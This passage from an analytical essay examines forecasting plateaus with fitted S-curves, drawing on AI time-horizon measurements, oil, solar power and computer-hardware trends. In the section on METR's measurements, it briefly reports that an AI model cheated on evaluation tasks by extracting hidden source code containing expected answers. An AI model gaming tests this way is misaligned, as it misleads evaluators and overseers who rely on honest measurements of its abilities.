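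With more noise, the interval was narrower, from about 73,000 to 958,000, and did not contain the true value. The index that Karami and colleagues propose measures only the interval's width, so the noisier fit scores better (1.1 against 1.9). For this reason, they warn against using the index alone and recommend checking in simulations how often the intervals contain the true value.

### When a fitted ceiling is a lower bound

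A biased estimate is still useful if we know which way it is biased. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping grows in proportion to y or faster, and as an upper bound if damping becomes strong as soon as y rises above zero.

In the table above, a logistic fit to a slowdown of exactly 10% gives a ceiling of ten times the current level. If damping grows with the square of y/K, the true ceiling is 3.2 times the current level, so the fit is too high. If damping grows with the square root, the true ceiling is 100 times the current level, so the fit is too low. With clean data, the logistic estimate is therefore a lower bound when damping sets in earlier than in the logistic curve, and an upper bound when it sets in later. This is the reverse of the suggested rule.

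The rule makes more sense for records in which growth has not measurably slowed. In those records, an estimate near 2y comes from the fitting method. The true ceiling may be far higher if damping starts late. It may also be lower, as with the curve that grows exponentially up to 90% of its ceiling.

In marketing, too, early estimates of the ceiling can be too high or too low. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, fitted the Bass model to data generated by a more general model. As they added data, the estimated ceiling fell when potential buyers differed from one another more than the Bass model assumes, and rose when buyers differed less. Results from real data were consistent with this. A forecaster who doesn't know which case applies can't tell in which direction an early estimate is wrong.

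### What does help

*Sigmoids behaving badly* gives as its simplest remedy not forecasting with fitted sigmoids at all. But it accepts that businesses and governments can't always wait for conclusive data, and its main advice is to use as much knowledge as possible from outside the data being fitted.

Knowledge of the mechanism is one kind, because a forecaster who knows why growth will slow can choose the right form of H instead of guessing it. But a more detailed model doesn't help if its parameters have to come from the same early data. Browning and Simpson compared the logistic curve with two more detailed growth models, using 22 simulated observations from the first five days of growth rather than the 21 days they otherwise used. They kept the noise low enough to estimate the early growth rate well. Their analysis indicated that, even in the detailed models, the early data held no usable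 information about the parameters that govern the later slowdown.

Knowing that the curve is symmetric would also help. If H(y)·y rises and falls symmetrically around its peak, the second half of the curve is the first half rotated about the inflection point, and the ceiling is twice the level at that point. The forecaster can estimate the ceiling once growth per year has peaked. Until then, the forecaster can't tell from symmetry where the peak will be, and needs some reason other than the data to believe the curve is symmetric.

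Waiting for data from beyond the inflection point works better. In simulations by Karami and colleagues, the 95% interval for the epidemic's final size did not narrow to less than a factor of ten until 50 time steps with the mildest noise and 60 with more. Those points were near or after the peak in new cases. By 90 steps, the estimates were almost exact. The growth rate was already well determined before the peak.

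Those simulations used the same equation to generate and fit the data, so they couldn't reveal errors from choosing the wrong curve. Fitting a more flexible curve doesn't remove the risk. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) presents a method that assumes only that a response rises towards a plateau, and takes the level at the end of the measured range as that plateau. If the curve is still rising there, the method reports a plateau anyway, with a narrow interval and no sign of a problem in the fit.

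It helps most to know the ceiling from a source other than the growth record. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. In a simple model where people mix at random, an epidemic reaches herd immunity after infecting a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That share is half if R₀ is 2 and two thirds if R₀ is 3. But R₀ is very uncertain early in an outbreak of a new disease.

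The outside information also has to be available at the time of the forecast. When Karami and colleagues applied their index to San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, they restricted its final size to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases. Twenty days of data were then enough to determine the other parameters fairly well. But the restriction came from the epidemic's final total, which nobody could have known on day 20.

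For transistors, physics might supply a ceiling in advance. A forecaster who had one could date the end of rapid growth much more accurately, even without knowing the form of damping. Suppose the early exponential, if it continued, would reach the ceiling at date D. A logistic curve has its inflection point exactly at D. The inflection point comes one doubling time earlier with the kinked damping term, half a doubling time earlier with damping that grows as the square of y/K, and two doubling times later with square-root damping. These dates span three doubling times, or about fifteen months for a quantity that grows fivefold a year.

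## How forecasts of a plateau have turned out

Until the ceiling is known from physics or some other outside source, a forecaster who expects growth to level off has to rely on past growth and judgement. People have forecast plateaus in oil, solar power and, most recently, the abilities of AI models, and enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Measuring ability in human working time

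METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works. AI systems typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

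Time horizons measure a model's ability, not the compute used to train it. Better training methods can raise a model's horizon without any extra FLOP, and a developer can use more FLOP and gain little. Either horizons or training compute could therefore plateau while the other kept growing. The case matters here because it is a recent, public attempt to find a plateau by fitting a curve.

METR itself fitted an exponential. When it introduced the measure in March 2025, it plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against release date and found a nearly straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019.

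### A sigmoid through fifteen models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, more than five months before the data ended. METR had also fitted a sigmoid in its original paper and reported an inflection point far in the future.

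A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a fitted inflection point also implies a plateau. GPT-5, released two months after the fitted inflection, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's measurements at the time. The fitted ceiling therefore can't have been much above twice that, or about four and a half hours.

The result depends on how the fit weights errors. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the raw horizons and minimised the squared errors, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about twelve times as much to the total error as missing GPT-4's by a factor of two. The six years of earlier growth therefore hardly affect the fit, even though they establish the exponential trend against which any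 bend would have to be measured.

Ge and colleagues measured fit by the average squared error, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, those figures correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR never tried to minimise that error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

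### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why growth might slow. They split a model's ability into what it gets from its basic training and what it gets from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers have explicitly trained models to do since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

γ₁ and γ₂ are constants estimated from the data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Base and reasoning each follow a separate logistic curve over time. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter four months after the paper appeared.

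Multiplying limited curves together could produce growth that looks exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first all the curves are rising, and their growth rates add up. Each curve drops out of the sum once it passes its inflection point, so the product grows more and more slowly and levels off after the last one. The airspeed record, an example from a Scott Alexander essay discussed below, rose similarly through three or four generations of engine before it stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

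A plateau is an assumption of this model, because the product of two bounded terms can't grow forever, whatever the data look like. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model levels off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one will come. They also tried exponential curves for the two terms. That version had an average squared error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential, even though it can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the reasoning term is set to zero. It did worse because they had fitted it to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons, so the error is a poor guide to which kind of growth is right.

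The paper's stated goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make "a rigorous forecast." According to the paper, data alone can't rule out either view, and continued exponential growth is plausible. But the abstract makes a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and the version accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML replaces the question in the title with a statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The fragility of the forecasts is well supported, but showing that growth is not exponential would require evidence that, by the paper's own account, does not exist.

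### What METR measured next

When the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate above the implied ceiling. On 19 December 2025 it had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. This estimate alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR stressed that such error bars should be taken seriously and that the true figure could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half.

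The next measurements were harder to reconcile with a ceiling of four and a half hours. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives about 12 hours for its Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March.

Part of the rise comes from a change in how METR measures time horizons. In late January, it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR's January 2026 announcement, this raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's tracker records that on 3 March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. But even if we raise the implied ceiling by 55%, as with GPT-5's horizon, it is about seven hours, and Opus 4.6 was well above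 that within weeks.

The two-part model did better, but its forecast was still too low. It stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, and that forecast was too low as well. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given roughly four hours by February 2026, or six and a half on the new tasks.

By the time the forecasts were due to diverge, METR's tasks had become too easy to distinguish between them. METR's February 2026 progress report described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May its tracker has carried a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested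 with the same basic setup. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Other evidence points mostly towards faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data it hadn't seen, a test Ge and colleagues lacked. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. So Ge and colleagues were probably right that reasoning had started a second wave, but wrong to expect it to subside so soon. METR later investigated Anthropic and estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate comes from the blogger Zvi's summary in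 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones).

Naam disputes the benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's data on its own research work, Naam argues that the length of task its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This claim and METR's measurements can both be correct, because the claim concerns messier work and a stricter success rate. If Naam is right, the slower growth matters a good deal to anyone who uses the chart to forecast what AI will do in offices.

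### Four curves through the same data

The failure of one sigmoid forecast doesn't show that growth is exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. It then fitted four trends to ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in time horizons), two curves that can speed up, and an S-curve with a ceiling. The newest AI model in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

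All four fitted about equally well, but they led to quite different forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month of human work and when it will reach 125 years.

| Growth in ability | One month of work (95% interval) | 125 years of work (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
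| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The S-curve levels off below one month of work in nearly every case. The data up to December 2025 gave no good reason to reject it and no reason to prefer it. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact, even though people have attempted some tasks only a few times and METR relied on experts' guesses for others.

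The author updated the post to add GPT-5.2 and an appendix that includes METR's older models, back to 2019, and the update note contains no retraction. A commenter involved in METR's work had suggested that the longer record would favour the straight line or a slightly faster curve. With the older models included, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though all of them fitted poorly around a bend in the record. In a reply, Korenblit fitted a line with one bend, in early 2024, and found growth more than seven times as steep after the bend as before it. The bent line fitted only slightly better than the straight one.

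The same discussion did weaken the post's other headline claim, that METR's horizons at 80% success are too high by a factor of ten, but it did not affect the finding about the four curves. The author admitted misdescribing what METR calculates, and a statistician who works with METR reported that a different Bayesian model gave higher 80% horizons than METR's.

Time horizons are also harder to interpret than compute, because a FLOP is a fixed unit while human working time is only a proxy for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend in horizons, but they see no reason why the link between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. If it changes, the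 horizon curve could bend in either direction with no change in the pace of underlying progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the broader point that the same progress looks linear on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and exponential on METR's chart. Whether there appears to be a plateau can therefore depend on the chart.

### Oil and solar power

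Plateau forecasts for physical quantities avoid that problem, and their record is mixed. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast American oil production. He started with geologists' estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce, 150 or 200 billion barrels, rather than inferring the total from the production curve. For each estimate, he drew a curve that rose and fell and added up to that total. The lower estimate gave a peak around 1965 and the higher one a peak around 1970. Production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day.

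Hubbert successfully forecast the 1970 peak in American oil production fourteen years ahead. His ceiling, the total amount of recoverable oil, was estimated independently of past growth in production. Raising that total by a third delayed the peak by only about five years, so he could be rather uncertain about it and still come close on the date. The success was temporary because his total included only the oil that drillers of his day could reach. After decades of decline, drilling in shale rock raised American production past its 1970 record in 2018 and to about 13 million barrels a day in 2023.

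Forecasts of a world peak have fared worse. In the same paper, Hubbert put it at about 2000. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in *Scientific American* in 1998 that conventional oil would probably start to decline before 2010. Total world oil output was then about 75 million barrels a day, and by 2023 it was above 100 million. Much of that growth came from sources they had not counted as conventional, such as shale and tar sands. A ceiling on one source of supply was therefore a poor guide to total output once producers could switch to another.

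Official outlooks for solar power also projected too little growth. In 2010 the International Energy Agency's main scenario had the world reaching about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015, and by the end of 2024 capacity was around 2,000 gigawatts, more than three doublings above the projection. Year after year, the agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual installations levelling off near their latest value. Capacity grows in a straight line when annual installations are constant, so these projections in effect put the inflection point in the present. S-curves fitted to early data tend to put it there too. The agency describes its scenarios as the consequences of stated policies and not as forecasts, although many readers used them as forecasts.

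Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) includes a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" that lists the Wharton sigmoid of Ge and colleagues first, then the solar outlooks, then United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off. Alexander chose these cases because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often plateau forecasts fail. They do show that forecasters can be right that growth must stop and still repeatedly get the date wrong.

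### A default for when the curve is silent

Alexander's preferred remedy is to understand the process, as an engineer could with jet engines or an epidemiologist with a disease. For people who don't understand it, he proposes a default he calls Lindy's Law, which is that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of this argument in 1993.

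The reasoning treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted a years and will last T years in all, the fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as the fraction being less than a/(a + t). So

chance of lasting at least t more years = a/(a + t)

Alexander illustrates the idea with geysers. The formula gives an 86% chance that a geyser will erupt within the next hour if it last erupted ten minutes ago, and a chance of about one in 900 million if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

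Alexander counts the current AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts two more years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts seven more years is one half, so the median is seven years. Alexander also writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because very long survival remains too likely. A similar formula with an average of seven years puts the chance of survival at (a/(a + t))², where a is the trend's current age and t is the number of further years. It gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years, and a median of less than three years. Knowing only the trend's age isn't enough to choose between the two formulas.

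The rule concerns the time until the trend changes shape. That change could be a plateau or a speed-up, like the one that may have happened in 2024, and the 22% covers both.

### Objections to the duration rule

Alexander concedes that people choose 2019 as the start date more or less arbitrarily, and mentions 2017 as an alternative. The table shows what other start dates would have given in May 2026.

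| The trend began with | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The possible bend in METR's data, early 2024 | 2.3 | 47% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Alexander's earlier date, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Epoch AI's long record of training compute, 2010 | 16 | 11% |

If one forecaster thinks reasoning models started a new trend in 2024 and another dates the trend from 2019, the first should therefore consider an early end twice as likely, even though they agree on every measurement.

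The physicist Carlton Caves disputed Gott's reasoning in 2000. He argued that it may be fair to assume we are seeing a trend at a random point in its life before we know its age, but once we do, the forecast also depends on how long we already expected such things to last. Gott's formula follows only if we had no idea of the scale, so that a lifetime of 1 to 10 years seemed as likely as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. For most things, we have some idea. Caves offered to bet Gott that each of six dogs more than ten years old would die before reaching twice its age. The formula gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, but dogs rarely live past 20.

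American oil is a similar case. In 1956 the industry was 97 years old, counting from the first commercial well in Pennsylvania, so the rule would have given only a 13% chance that growth would end within fourteen years. Hubbert did much better because he knew roughly how much oil there was. AI forecasters also have some relevant knowledge, such as what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them. Alexander agrees that such knowledge should come first. He objects to people who predict a plateau without a model of the process or a reason to depart from the default.

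Sandberg and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the rule predicts how long growth will last rather than the level it will reach. Seven more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 78,000. METR's horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and seven more years at that rate from Opus 4.5's level would mean tasks that take a person nearly two thousand working years. The rule gives even odds of at least that much growth without using any information about whether it is possible.

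The duration rule assumes we know nothing about how long the growth will last. If we assume instead that we know nothing about how high it will go, we get the best guess described earlier, a ceiling at only twice the current level. An exponential growing fivefold a year reaches that ceiling in 5.2 months, while the duration rule puts the chance of growth ending within that time at about 6%.

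## How computer hardware trends have slowed or stopped

If trends slow down noticeably before they stop, a forecaster who watches a trend's growth rate might do better than one who uses only its age or current level.

People who have studied the hardware record disagree about whether early growth trends reveal the ceiling. Some expect growth to slow gradually long before it meets a limit, so they take a falling growth rate as a sign that the ceiling is near. They often cite the fastest supercomputers, which have improved more slowly since about 2013. Others think hardware trends continue unchanged until they hit a physical constraint and then break suddenly, like the kinked curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling or beyond. Clock speed is the best example of such a break.

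### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processor had stopped growing by 2004, though an observer in 1999 would have seen its growth speeding up. The speed doubled twice from 1989 to 1994, from 25 to 100 megahertz, and three times in the next six years, reaching 800 megahertz at the end of 1999.

| Period | Intel's top clock speed (GHz) | Implied doubling time |
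|---|---|---|
| March 2000 – August 2001 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.4 years |
| August 2001 – November 2002 | 2.0 to 3.06 | 2.0 years |
| November 2002 – November 2004 | 3.06 to 3.8 | 6.4 years |
| November 2004 – March 2024 | 3.8 to 6.2 (in short bursts) | 27 years |

Clock-speed data showed little sign of a slowdown even in late 2002, when the doubling time was two years, which was normal for the 1990s. The slowdown became visible less than two years before the exponential trend ended. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* still showed clock speed rising exponentially to 2016, based on a 2002 industry roadmap. Actual growth fell far short of that projection (Rieber 2014, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*).

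The explanation lies in a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in every dimension and also reduce its voltage by a factor of 1.4. It then takes up half the area. It stores less charge, so it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

When a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, the square of its voltage falls by a factor of 2, and its frequency rises by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then uses half the power on half the area, so a square millimetre of chip gets no hotter. For about thirty years this rule, now known as Dennard scaling, let manufacturers make chips denser and faster at once.

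The voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Leakage rises about tenfold or more for every tenth of a volt cut from the threshold. Intel's processors went from 5 volts in 1993 to around 1.4 in 2004, and voltages have fallen little since. If voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4 and run 1.4 times as fast, each one uses as much power as before but twice as many fit in the same area, so heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

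Growth in clock speed depended on lowering the voltage, which had a minimum. That minimum had no effect on speed while there was still room to lower the voltage.

An observer in 1999 could have foreseen the problem from data on chip power. In a conference talk that year, Fred Pollack of Intel plotted chips' power per unit area rising past that of a hot plate and towards that of a nuclear reactor. Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, used about 15 watts, and the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 used 115. Pollack's forecast relied on knowing what clock speed depended on, which no one could have learned from the clock-speed curve alone.

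After 2004, manufacturers used additional transistors to put several processors on each chip, and computing power kept growing. A forecaster who had used clock speed to measure overall computing power would have wrongly concluded that growth had ended.

### Memory

Improvement in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, slowed in stages. Hennessy and Patterson, in a textbook quoted by Rieber, write that the capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once. Density now doubles about once a decade.

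Physical limits have also slowed DRAM scaling. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to read reliably. A narrower capacitor must be taller to keep the same surface area, and tall, thin capacitors are increasingly hard to build.

DRAM growth slowed gradually and visibly, but logistic forecasts based on the slowdown would have put the ceiling too low in both 2005 and 2010. An observer in 1993, five years before the first slowdown, would have seen steady exponential growth. By 2005, growth had run at three quarters of its old rate for seven years. A logistic curve that has slowed by that much has two doublings left before its ceiling, but DRAM has since grown by about three doublings and hasn't stopped. In 2010, when growth had fallen to three eighths of its original rate, the same calculation puts the ceiling at only 1.6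 times that year's level. Density has roughly tripled since then. These figures are rough because they mix capacity per chip with capacity per unit area.

DRAM is also weaker evidence for sudden endings than it seemed in 2021. Its capacity and price seemed to have stalled after about 2010, but with more years of data, the stall looks like a change to a slower but fairly steady pace. Manufacturers plan to stack DRAM cells in layers, as they already do in flash memory, which could start another period of faster growth.

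Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the faster kind of memory built into processor chips. An SRAM cell stores one bit and usually has six transistors, so one might expect it to shrink as transistors do. The table gives the size of the smallest standard SRAM cell by chip generation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The generation names no longer correspond to any measured length.

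| TSMC generation | Volume production | Cell area (square micrometres) | Density gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | 0.074 | – |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 0.042 | 1.8× |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 0.027 | 1.6× |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 0.021 | 1.3× |
| 3 nm (second version) | 2023 | 0.021 | none |

SRAM density nearly tripled in the three years to 2018. The first weak gain came in 2020, so the slowdown was visible in the density data about three years before the 2023 generation, which brought no gain. TSMC claims a gain of just under 20% for its 2-nanometre generation, so SRAM density has not stopped growing entirely, and it is too early to know whether it will settle into a slow trend as DRAM did. Rieber shows that the price of SRAM fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly from 1990, decades before the cells stopped shrinking.

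Some trends break for reasons unrelated to physical limits. The cost of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a time and were still fairly flat when Rieber wrote about them in 2014. No one could have predicted the floods from past prices or from an analysis of magnetic storage.

### Supercomputers

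Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The leader reached about 60 billion FLOP/s in June 1993, and China's Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 quadrillion FLOP/s in June 2013. The top speed therefore doubled nineteen times in twenty years, multiplying by about 1.9 each year.

Growth since then has been much slower. China's LineShine, which took first place in June 2026 according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), runs at 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). This is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2, but if the old trend had continued, the top machine would be about a hundred times faster than LineShine.

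In 2008, the top of the TOP500 list of supercomputers showed no sign of a slowdown. The top machine's performance had doubled about every thirteen months since 1993, and it doubled every twelve months over the next five years. The slowdown appeared earlier at the bottom of the list, where the performance of the 500th machine grew by about 90% a year until 2008 and by only about 55% a year in the years that followed.

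Supercomputer growth slowed after 2013 but later picked up a little, whereas a gradual approach to a ceiling should have made it keep declining. The combined speed of all 500 machines, a steadier measure than the speed of the leader alone, grew by about 36% a year from June 2013 to November 2021, when it stood at 3.04 exaflop/s according to The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports 19.57 exaflop/s for November 2026, which implies growth of 45% a year since November 2021. In the last six months, however, the total rose by only 4.4%.

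Even that latest dip probably has little to do with how many transistors fit on a chip. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since the list began. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up the memory and other components that supercomputers need. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. AI companies measure computing power in less precise arithmetic, so the two growth rates aren't strictly comparable. But AI chips face the same physical limits as the chips in public supercomputers, so a nearby hardware ceiling is an unlikely explanation for a slowdown that mainly affects one group of buyers.

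LineShine is 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2, mostly because it does about 27 times as much computing per joule. Its power draw is only 2.4 times as high, at 42.2 megawatts compared with about 17.8. AI companies have since shown that governments could have bought larger machines than they did. The end of Dennard scaling had made each increase in speed more expensive to power, and public budgets did not grow enough to make up for it.

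### Density as a series of waves

Clock speed, memory and supercomputers each slowed at least once without recovering their old pace, but transistor density may have slowed many times and recovered each time. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) compared several curves using the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and later from Intel.

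The simplest model was an exponential with one change of pace, which doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. Its errors were systematic, since all the data from 1999 onwards lay above it. A sum of two logistic curves fitted better, and a sum of six fitted better still. The corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, was −26 for the exponential, −40 for two curves and −46 for six.

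| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling of the wave (transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 18 |
| B | 1972 | 350 |
| C | 1980 | 2,800 |
| D | 1991 | 31,000 |
| E | 1999 | 680,000 |
| F | 2008 | about 10 million |

(The paper's table has a much higher ceiling for the last wave, but that figure lies outside its own confidence interval and looks like a misprint.)

In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly at all for at least three years. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to changes in technique. Photolithography and the first flat transistors started wave A, the MOSFET (a new kind of transistor) may have started wave B, and silicon gates coincided with wave C. The last wave may reflect printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers.

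If they are right, a ceiling fitted to the current wave applies only to that wave's technique. Suppose an observer in the mid-1980s had noticed wave C flattening and correctly estimated its ceiling at 2,800 transistors per square millimetre. By 2020, the densest processors had more than 40,000 times that density.

The observer also could not have detected the next wave in advance. Burg and Ausubel's waves have an average growth rate of 0.8 per year. A wave whose ceiling is ten times today's density, and whose midpoint is ten years away, adds 10 × e^(−8), or about 0.3%, to today's density. The data therefore show when the current technique is running out, but they contain almost no information about whether another will replace it. An engineer who knows which techniques laboratories are developing can judge that much better.

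The evidence for exactly six waves is not strong. Six logistic curves have eighteen parameters, and the record has at most one reading a year for 55 years. Intel also released new generations in steps, so some alternation between jumps and pauses would appear even if the underlying techniques improved smoothly. Burg and Ausubel's argument that growth was not a plain exponential is safer, but a departure from exponential growth doesn't by itself imply a ceiling. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues also rejected the plain exponential for six long records of information technology, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, because growth in those records had sped up over time.

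Burg and Ausubel then forecast the end of the whole series by fitting one more S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves. The curve suggested that density would level off after "one or possibly two more pulses". They call this step speculative, and it estimates a ceiling from only six points. The result also depended on which company's chips they counted. Apple's M1, a processor made by TSMC, has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or 133 million per square millimetre. It went on sale nine months before the paper appeared, and its density was thirteen times the ceiling of Intel's last wave. Intel was years late with its new generation of chips at the time, so the plateau in the data was specific to Intel.

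### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Engineers have also underestimated how dense transistors could become, even when they understood the physics well. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor's channel, the path that current takes through it, could not usefully be shorter than about a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers reached that length in the late 1990s and went on to make shorter channels. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that transistors were approaching several fundamental limits at once, with no known solutions. One problem was that the insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming only a few atoms thick.

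The layer could not get much thinner, so in 2007 Intel replaced it with a different material that could be thicker and still do the same job. Strained silicon, in which electrons move more easily, had arrived a few years earlier, and in 2011 Intel began making transistors as upright fins instead of flat strips. Packan was right about the obstacles, but each applied only to a particular design, and the industry switched to new designs that avoided them.

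His warning came in the same year that Pollack, also at Intel, warned about heat. Only Pollack's came true within a few years, because nobody found a substitute for lowering the voltage. A long list of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt the next one, but it would not have justified dismissing Pollack's. Such lists also leave out forecasts that were too optimistic, such as the 2002 clock-speed roadmap.

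Later forecasts that density growth would end around 2020 have held up better. Kressel's OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?* reports that industry sources expected transistor density to take ten years to double instead of two. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 were only about 35% denser than those of 2020, a pace at which doubling takes more than eleven years. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it stops just before chips from TSMC's 2-nanometre generation reached buyers, and new generations have made up for earlier lags in density. If Burg and Ausubel's waves are real, a few flat years are normal. A chip's average density also depends on how much SRAM it carries, because logic circuits continue to shrink while SRAM hardly does.

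### Targets and research effort

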